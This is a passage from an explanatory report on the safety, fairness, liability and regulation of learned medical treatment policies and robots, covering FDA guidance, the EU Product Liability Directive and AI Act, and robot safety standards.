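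More animal and human research is likely. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the US insurer Medmarc, reports that in August 2026 the government research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots. The projects include microrobots and robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Autonomy could be valuable for strokes because delay destroys brain tissue and a specialist may be far away. But a distant or less specialised supervisor would find it harder to notice an error and take over.

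### What the FDA has asked for

Surgeons have used robots for decades, but the FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 appears to be the first formal guidance on them from its device centre, Medmarc writes. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, describes a 50-page document on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a device. It covers the following areas, among others:

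- the stability of the system and the delay between command and movement
- control of the instruments' motion and position
- what the surgeon can see
- software, wireless links and cybersecurity
- clinical data, labelling and training

The draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. The boundary is unclear for a robot that completes a task alone while a surgeon watches, because it is both autonomous and supervised. Developers therefore need to know how autonomous a robot can be before the draft stops applying to it.

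Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes these requests in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The request about testing and simulation matters most for learned policies, because simulators model the contact between instruments and soft tissue poorly.

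The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on December 2 and 3, 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share their experience and help the agency weigh benefits against risks. The planned topics included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. According to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

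| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it bind manufacturers? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation before a surgical robot goes on sale | In force | Yes |
| Guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices | Draft | No, and the final version would still be a set of recommendations |
| Workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices | Held | No |

The FDA's separate discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices is not binding either, since it is neither draft guidance nor policy, as the law firm Katten notes. Manufacturers who ignore a recommendation still take a risk, because the FDA can ask for other evidence that the device is safe and effective before authorising its sale. The developer of an autonomous surgical robot also needs that authorisation, but has no dedicated FDA guidance on how to show that a supervising surgeon could stop the robot in time. Surgical robot guidance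 is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

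## Fairness, explanation and liability

A learned system can meet a limit on average harm while harming one group far more often than others. After an accident, investigators may not be able to tell why the system acted as it did, and the law may hold someone liable who had little control over it.

### How unequal treatment enters a sequence of decisions

Sensors are one source of unequal treatment. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high on darker skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings of 92–96%, which look acceptable, with blood samples taken at almost the same time. The true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the pairs from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

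Suppose a policy gives extra oxygen once a patient's oxygen saturation reading drops below 92%, and the true level falls from 94% by one point an hour. With an accurate sensor, treatment starts after three hours, at 91%. If the sensor reads three points too high, treatment starts after six hours, at 88%. This error goes in the same direction every time, so it doesn't cancel out over many readings as random errors tend to.

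A proxy, a convenient substitute for the measure that matters, can also cause unequal treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected US patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated them as needing less care. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software only predicted costs, but a policy whose reward includes cost savings could learn the same bias.

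In sequential systems, earlier decisions also affect the evidence for later ones. Zhao notes that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the observed benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even less. For example, a reminder call might raise clinic attendance from 50% to 60% in two groups. If the records cover 1,000 calls to the first group, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit is about 7 to 13 percentage points. With only 50 calls to the second group, it is about −4 to 24. A cautious policy that calls only groups with a clearly positive benefit will never call the second group, so it will never collect the missing evidence. Conservative offline learning can have this effect because it lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the records.

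### Equal action, equal benefit and equal outcome

Suppose a policy divides 100 home visits between two groups of 100 patients each, with at most one visit per patient. Without visits, 20 patients in group A and 40 in group B would be readmitted to hospital. A visit lowers a patient's risk of readmission by 10 percentage points in group A and 30 in group B.

| Aim | Visits to A and B | Readmissions in A | Readmissions in B | Total |
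|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal action | 50 and 50 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Equal benefit | 75 and 25 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 45 |
| Equal outcome | 25 and 75 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Fewest readmissions | 0 and 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Equal benefit prevents 7.5 readmissions in each group, but it leaves the original gap of 20 between them and has the highest total. A reward that counts only readmissions would give group A no visits. Zhao argues that no single fairness measure can settle such a dispute and that studies should state which aim they chose. Bailo, Nittari and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World*, prefer to "level up", improving results for the disadvantaged group without worsening care for others. That is harder when the number of visits is fixed, because each extra visit to one group is taken from the other.

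Developers can turn the chosen aim into a safety requirement by setting a separate limit on harm for each group. They need enough patients in every group to test whether a policy stays within those limits. If a policy harms none of 20 patients in a small group, its true rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 14%.

### Whom a robot fails to see

A robot that stops for people protects only the people it detects. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors designed for cars and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The detectors also showed a gender bias at night. These results may not apply to factory or hospital robots, which work at closer range and often have other sensors, but they are a good reason to test those robots for similar biases.

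An overall detection rate can hide poor performance on a small group. If a robot detects 99.9% of adults and 80% of children, and 2% of the people it meets are children, its overall rate is 99.5%. It would pass a 99% requirement while missing one child in five. A collision is also likely to injure a child more seriously than an adult.

Mobility aids change a person's shape and speed. Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) trained a detector for a hospital robot to distinguish people on foot from people using wheelchairs, crutches or walking frames. There are far fewer public measurements of how often robots miss these groups than of how often they miss pedestrians in general. Even with perfect detection, the safe distance depends on how fast a person approaches. The light-curtain calculation for the Siemens humanoid used an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second, but a powered wheelchair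 can travel at 1.8 metres per second on a British pavement. That speed would increase the required distance from 1.9 to 2.1 metres.

### What an explanation needs to provide

A clinician looking at a recommended dose needs to know whether the policy failed to account for something visible at the bedside, how often similar patients received that dose, and what change in the patient would alter the recommendation. An accident investigator needs a record of the software version, the data it received, its recommendation, what the screen showed, and what the clinician ordered. For a robot, the record should show whether the sensors detected the person, what movement the policy proposed, and whether a safety filter changed it. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether the robot failed to detect the person or detected them and kept moving.

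Most explanation software only ranks the inputs that influenced the output. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the policy's behaviour on slightly altered copies of a case, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a result among the inputs. Bailo and colleagues report that both can be unstable and that different methods can give different explanations for the same case.

Explanation methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.2 if blood pressure is low or lactate is high, and zero otherwise. If a patient has both, changing either input alone to a normal value leaves the dose at 0.2, so a method that measures the effect of changing one input at a time gives both an importance of zero. SHAP instead divides the 0.2 between the inputs by adding them in every possible order and averaging their effects.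 Whichever is added first raises the dose by 0.2 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.1.

An explanation can also be plausible and wrong about the policy. Suppose the screen lists low blood pressure as the main reason for a large dose, which any doctor would find reasonable. An investigator reruns the policy with normal pressure and gets the same dose, then corrects the lactate value, which came from another patient, and the dose drops to zero. The investigator can run these checks only if the hospital has kept the original inputs and the exact version of the policy.

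An explanation can describe the policy correctly without identifying what helps the patient. In the earlier example of confounding, a display could correctly show that 95% of similar patients who received fluid survived, yet a patient who already had too much fluid could die if given more. More generally, Zhao points out that the plausibility of an after-the-fact explanation is not evidence that it identifies the true cause.

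Bailo and colleagues report that some researchers want simple, readable models to replace opaque ones in high-stakes settings, while others point out that simpler models are less accurate for some tasks. For sepsis dosing, using a simple model may sacrifice little, since nobody has shown that complex policies treat patients better. There is no comparably simple model for a robot that works from camera images, so investigators will depend more on logs and reruns.

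### Who can be answerable

| Party | What it controls | Usual basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the device or policy | Training, testing, warnings and updates | Product liability or negligence |
| Hospital | Purchase, staff training and local settings | Its own negligence, or that of its staff |
| Clinician | The final treatment decision | Professional negligence |
| Robot integrator, the company that builds a robot into a workplace | Tools, speeds, layout and safeguards | Product liability for the finished system, or negligence |

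Negligence requires proof that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care. Product liability is usually strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

### The liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that the law in England and Wales directs claims towards the doctor. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine, and a liability sink absorbs blame that others should share. The argument has four steps:

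1. NHS guidance says that a healthcare professional must take the final decision, and may be legally accountable for it.
2. A product claim against the developer is difficult and expensive, because the patient has to find and prove a defect in opaque software. Software sold without hardware does not even appear to count as a product under the 1987 Consumer Protection Act.
3. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital is liable for its employee's negligence, so there is a defendant who can pay.
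4. The doctor can seek a contribution from the developer, but faces the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. He and his co-authors expect some doctors to respond to this risk by switching the software off. But Medical Protection, a doctors' organisation quoted in Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck*, warns that clinicians could face negligence claims for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice.

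One objection is that the hospital normally pays the damages, but Lawton and colleagues answer that the claim still depends on finding the doctor at fault, which can harm the doctor's mental health. Another objection is that a doctor is not negligent merely for disagreeing with software that does better on average. The legal test is what a responsible doctor would do for that patient, who may differ from the average. This gives doctors less reason to fear being sued for rejecting advice, but it is less help to a doctor who followed bad advice without being able to check it. The overall argument is based on the structure of the law rather than a count of court decisions, so it shows where claims are likely to go but not how often doctors have lost.

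Lawton and colleagues prefer to redesign the software. For example, it could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient would decide together. They argue that doctors can fairly accept liability for decisions they understand. But predictions learned from confounded records can mislead a doctor just as a recommendation can, and they would look like neutral information.

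Insurance could also spread the cost. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and developers to pool their risks. British law already does something similar for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect or a driver's mistake. There is no equivalent rule for medical software.

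### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product. The text published by the Council of the European Union changes the position of learned systems in several ways:

- **Learning after sale.** Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later through updates or machine learning under its control.
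- **Evidence.** Courts can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so. They must also presume one if the product lacks logging that the law requires.
- **Complexity.** If proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.
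- **Several makers.** The manufacturer of a robot and the maker of a defective component are both liable for the full damage. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its manufacturer, except for harm from parts that the change did not affect.

Under the last rule, a robot integrator that retrains an arm's policy for a new task could become liable for the modified robot. A hospital that retrains a dosing policy might be liable too, because "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is less clear whether this covers a public hospital, since the rules on first use refer to commercial activity.

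The directive partly addresses the liability-sink argument. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so telling doctors to check every dose would not excuse a dangerous policy. A third party's failure to prevent the harm also does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient. The directive makes the developer easier to sue, but it does not protect the doctor, because it leaves national negligence law in place.

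Courts will still have to decide what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the needs of its intended users. A robot for a children's ward that often fails to detect children would probably be defective. A sepsis policy is harder to judge, because some patients die even with good treatment and experts disagree about the right dose.

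Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. A developer might argue this about a rare failure of a neural network. But the directive says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. It is uncertain how courts will reconcile the two, and the answer may differ between countries. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

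As of 5 December 2026, the new rules do not yet apply. They will cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, and countries have until 9 December to pass their own laws. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules take effect on 9 December and cover apps and AI systems. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives bind governments.

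Systems already on sale stay under the old rules unless they later change substantially. A sepsis policy sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major retraining in 2027.

A separate EU proposal, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation.

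### Britain and the United States

Britain has not adopted the directive, although Northern Ireland must implement it, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes reforms to the 1987 Act, including updating makers' defences for digital products and restarting the time limit for claims when a producer substantially modifies a product. The consultation opened in October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. These are still proposals, so the gaps that Lawton and colleagues describe remain.

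US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the law scholar Mindy Duffourc notes that one state classified an online gambling app as a product and another did not. She also argues that the usual test for defects suits AI poorly, because the test examines a product's fixed condition and AI products have behaviour.

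Two lawsuits over surgical robots suggest how liability may work in practice, though neither robot used a learned policy. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the surgical team had to finish without it. The patient sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, and lost before trial because he had no expert evidence that a defect caused his injuries. The EU's new presumptions are meant to help claimants in this position. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's highest court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot. A developer that knows its policy works poorly for some patients might have a similar duty.

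Federal approval can also block claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has received the FDA's full premarket approval. Manufacturers have much less protection when a device reaches the market through the less demanding clearance route, as many surgical robots do.

Product liability does little for people whom a system treats unfairly if they cannot prove an injury. Someone whom an outreach policy repeatedly passes over may never learn of it, and to win a claim would have to show that a missed call caused a later illness. Anti-discrimination law can apply to such cases. A 2024 US rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as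 inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty to identify these tools might not cover a policy that never receives a patient's race but relies on an oximeter that misreads darker skin.

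## Regulation and technical standards

Liability law applies mainly after someone has been hurt. Other laws determine what a maker must show, and to whom, before a product goes on sale. In medicine, a regulator or an independent body usually examines the evidence for riskier products. Robot makers more often check their own products against technical standards.

### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk.

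| Device | Usual route to market | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, low risk | Mostly no review before sale | Compliance with general rules on manufacturing quality, registration and reporting of harm |
| Class II, moderate risk | 510(k) notification | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale |
| New type with low or moderate risk | De Novo request | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, are enough to make it safe and effective |
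| Class III, high risk | Premarket approval | Evidence, normally including clinical studies, that this device is safe and effective |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through the 510(k) route. The majority are in radiology, cardiology and neurology, where software mostly reads images and signals. These devices set little precedent for a learned policy that chooses treatment.

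The 510(k) route requires the maker to compare a new device with an older one, known as a predicate. A new insulin controller may have a predicate, because the FDA created a class II category for such controllers in 2019. If the new controller uses a learned policy, its maker would also have to show that the different technology does not raise different questions of safety. A sepsis dosing policy has no obvious predicate. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, but choosing a dose is a different use, so the maker would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

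### When decision support counts as a device

Some software does not have to go through this process. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), sets out the four conditions that software must all meet to be excluded.

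| Condition | Would the AI Clinician's sepsis policy meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Probably not, because it uses repeated vital signs |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms and some test results | Only in part |
| 3. It supports a clinician's decision without giving a specific directive | Probably not, because it recommends one pair of doses |
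| 4. It lets the clinician review the basis of the advice, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software | Doubtful, because the decision is urgent |

Faruq and Deoras give a closely comparable example for the first condition. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration is a device, even if the readings come from the patient's electronic record. A sepsis alarm is also a device because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

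The FDA made an exception to the third condition in January 2026. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option, such as a specific antibiotic, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. Critics had argued that the previous guidance held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

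The exception would not help the sepsis policy, because the policy fails other conditions and experts disagree about the right dose. It matters more for slower decisions, such as adjusting a tablet's dose after occasional blood tests. A developer might argue that its software always finds the one appropriate dose. Faruq and Deoras give examples of the exception but no general test for when only one option is appropriate.

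Urgency matters because of automation bias. The FDA reasons that clinicians with little time cannot weigh other information, so they depend more on the software. The exception can therefore cover a prediction of future heart problems, but not the same prediction for the next 24 hours.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by providing a plain-language account of how they built and tested the software, along with relevant facts about the patient. But in the experiments by Nagendran and colleagues, explanations had little effect on how closely doctors followed a recommended dose. A developer could therefore provide everything the FDA recommends without giving doctors a practical way to catch a bad dose.

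### The draft on AI-enabled devices

For AI software that counts as a device, the FDA's main advice on what makers should put in the application is a draft from January 2025. It recommends that they describe the model, the sources of the training and test data, how they kept the two apart, how well the device works for different groups of patients, what users will see, and how they will monitor performance after release. Taylor reports that finishing this guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version would still consist of recommendations.

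The draft suits systems whose output a tester can compare with an accepted right answer, but most sepsis dosing decisions have no such answer. A developer could follow the whole draft and still not know whether the FDA would accept off-policy evaluation or want a randomised trial.

Since 16 November 2026, following an executive order, the FDA has used "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in new publications. According to FDA (2026), the change creates no new requirement for manufacturers, and existing documents keep the old terms until their next revision. Anyone searching for FDA documents therefore needs both sets of terms.

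### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Its definition covers models that produce "derived synthetic content" such as text and images (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A language model that writes treatment advice would fit this definition, but the AI Clinician would not, because it looks up one of 25 dose combinations for the patient's state.

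FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states on the paper's web page that it is not proposing a policy or telling makers what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers. The ideas are largely untested, since the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

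The paper sorts functions by how independently they act and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarises how much fluid a patient has received |
| Action-directing | Recommends a vasopressor dose |
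| Action-taking with a clinician's supervision | Changes the pump rate while a nurse watches |
| Fully autonomous | Changes the pump rate with nobody watching |

Lenz compares the axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, more autonomy means less oversight and therefore a higher probability of harm.

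The steps are a rough guide to that probability because supervision varies so much within one step. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 dose recommendations are unsafe. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors would have stopped 83% of unsafe doses, so about 2 of the 10 would reach patients. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 99% of all recommendations. If they adopted unsafe ones just as readily, nearly all 10 would reach patients, almost six times as many, even though both systems are action-directing.

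The paper's other main idea is to assess a device's "competency", as medicine does with doctors through training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic checks. Benchmarking first tests clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour with fixed, reusable tests. Clinical confirmation then checks the device in more realistic conditions, using methods such as past patient data, silent mode, people acting as patients, clinician review and prospective studies.

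These options are not interchangeable for a treatment policy, because past data and silent-mode testing cannot show that the policy benefits patients. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not match levels of evidence to positions on the two axes or relate those positions to the three existing device classes.

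More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them, especially when distinguishing information from direction. The Chamber also fears that small differences in placement could bring large differences in regulation, so makers would design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. The Chamber represents device makers, who gain from lighter rules, but its objection about inconsistent placement would also hold for a strict regulator, because two reviewers who place the same product on different steps cannot regulate it consistently.

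Patient-facing software is another point of disagreement. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's reasoning that patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise an error. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what the patient does with the information. Information that a patient will discuss at a later appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately. Both points can be true, and the Chamber's is a reason to assess every step from the software's output to treatment.

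The comparison with doctors has also drawn criticism. The Chamber argues that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Robot experiments by Bhamidipaty and colleagues support this concern, because models that almost always behaved well in text made dangerous mistakes when they controlled a simulated robot. An examiner can assume that a doctor who passes a written test will recognise a syringe, but not that a model will. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties. Lenz regards the two parts of the assessment as ordinary verification and validation under other names, and thinks the paper skips the earlier step of explaining how makers should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

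Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. Evaluation is harder when a device is built on another company's model, but the FDA would still require the device maker to evaluate the finished product. The agency suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with it, which device makers could then cite in their applications.

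Firm rules may take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI in devices in 2019, and final guidance on one of the paper's main ideas, plans for changing a model after release, followed in 2025. Guidance on generative AI could come faster, since Taylor reports that a draft is also a priority for this fiscal year.

### How EU law divides the field

Three EU laws matter most for these systems. The Medical Device Regulation covers medical devices, including software. The Machinery Regulation covers most robots outside medicine. The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk.

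Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a riskier device must satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to check products. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis policy would almost certainly be in this class. The regulation generally requires a study with patients for class III devices, though not necessarily a randomised one. Closed-loop treatment systems are also in class III, so letting the policy control the pumps would not raise its class. Hospitals that build devices for their own patients are exempt from most of the regulation if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

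A medical device that uses AI is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess it. Its maker will have to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, log the system's operation, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that makers need were late.

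| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because other product laws already protect people equally well |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
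| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Deadlines published before July 2026 are therefore out of date. The earlier deadline for medical devices was August 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Outside the public sector, a system already on sale before its deadline stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of product, so a company that sells a single dosing system in July 2028 could keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new duties. This spares makers from recertifying established products, but it also encourages them to release products early and avoid significant design changes.

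Medical device makers face two sets of rules, an outcome they had hoped to avoid. The trade association MedTech Europe says the European Parliament wanted to build the AI requirements into the laws for each type of product, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel rules for medical devices. A separate December 2025 proposal could still reverse this. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the proposal would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific ones later. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council progress report. Developers preparing for August 2028 therefore can't be sure which duties will apply.

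Machinery did get the simpler arrangement, so most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, a date IBF Solutions traces to an official correction. Makers could therefore sell robots under it for up to 18 months before its AI requirements are complete. It already has some relevant rules, including one that bars a machine with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond its defined task and movement space.

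### Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device rules date from 2002 and derive from older EU law, which often put software in a lower risk class than the EU does now. The UK government considers that the EU's proposed reforms would bring EU law broadly closer to current British policy (*COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*).

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade notes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 EM* (2026) that the EU's Machinery Regulation is among the laws listed in the Windsor Framework, the agreement under which some EU product rules apply in Northern Ireland. A warehouse robot in Belfast would therefore have to meet the EU regulation, while one in Leeds would come under Britain's own machinery regulations of 2008.

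### The legal force of robot standards

A law can give a technical standard legal effect. In the EU, the Commission publishes lists of harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Publication by the standards body ISO alone does not create this presumption. A manufacturer can use another method but must then show that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) updated the machinery list in September 2026, under the 2006 directive that the Machinery Regulation is about to replace.

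In the United States, no regulator has to approve an industrial robot's behaviour before sale. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The US version of ISO 10218:2025 is voluntary, but inspectors can cite such standards as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard, and buyers can require compliance by contract.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
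| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as ones that help people walk | 2014 edition, with a revision extending it to service robots more generally |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft at the last available check |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 as a report, with no requirements |
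| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI and functional safety | Intended to set requirements, and still in drafting in 2025 |

The second part of ISO 10218 applies to the robot integrator rather than the maker of the arm. ISO 25785-1 is a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies can still change it substantially, and it must pass a wider vote before publication. A company can design to the draft but cannot claim compliance with a finished standard.

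Functional safety standards cover the parts of a machine that must work to keep people safe. They were written for conventional hardware and software. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which many others are based, recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. TR 5469 is less restrictive and classifies AI by how a system uses it and how well engineers can assure it.

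On the first scale, an AI component may carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect safety only indirectly, or be isolated so that it cannot affect safety. On the second scale, class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that give enough confidence. For class III technology, engineers know of no adequate set of methods. Engineers can use the report to locate a problem, but manufacturers cannot certify a robot against it.

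China is writing standards specifically for humanoid robots. Its industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in late 2025, and a framework followed in early 2026. The framework is mostly a plan for further standards, on subjects from computing and limbs to complete robots, with safety and ethics as a separate branch. Chinese national standards are mandatory if they have the prefix GB and voluntary if they have the prefix GB/T.

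### A sepsis policy under these rules

If a company wanted to sell the AI Clinician as bedside advice in the US, the product would almost certainly count as a medical device, and the company would have to agree with the FDA on a regulatory route and suitable evidence. The discussion paper would not cover it because the policy is not generative, nor would the guidance on closed-loop devices, because the policy only gives advice. In the EU, the company would need a notified body's approval and probably a clinical study, and from August 2028 it would also have to comply with the AI Act.

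These rules would subject the policy to serious scrutiny, and the requirement for clinical evidence addresses the main weakness of estimates from past records. But none of them limits sudden dose changes or specifies how much better than doctors the policy has to be. The company would propose those criteria, and reviewers would judge whether they were adequate. The limit chosen could alone determine whether the policy passed, as in Jia and colleagues' study.

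### A warehouse humanoid under these rules

Suppose another company sells a two-legged robot that carries boxes in a warehouse. One learned policy chooses its tasks and arm movements, and another keeps it upright. A light curtain triggers a stop if a person comes near, as in the Siemens study.

ISO 10218 is useful for a humanoid's arms and stop function, but it was not designed for a machine that falls over without power. ISO 13482 was written for personal care robots, not industrial ones. ISO 25785-1 is meant for robots that need power to stay upright, but it isn't finished. The EU's machinery law requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and does not allow a power failure to cause danger. A humanoid can meet the second requirement only if something other than its balancing policy protects people, such as keeping them far enough away that it can't fall on them.

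The rules on independent assessment are also hard to apply. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for machine learning that has "self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function. The company could argue that this requirement doesn't cover its balancing policy, because the policy stopped learning before sale and its purpose is walking. But when the light curtain triggers a stop, the policy has to bring the robot safely to a standstill, so it appears to perform part of the safety function. If the company's argument succeeds, no independent body has to examine the policy, even though its failure could make the robot fall on a worker.

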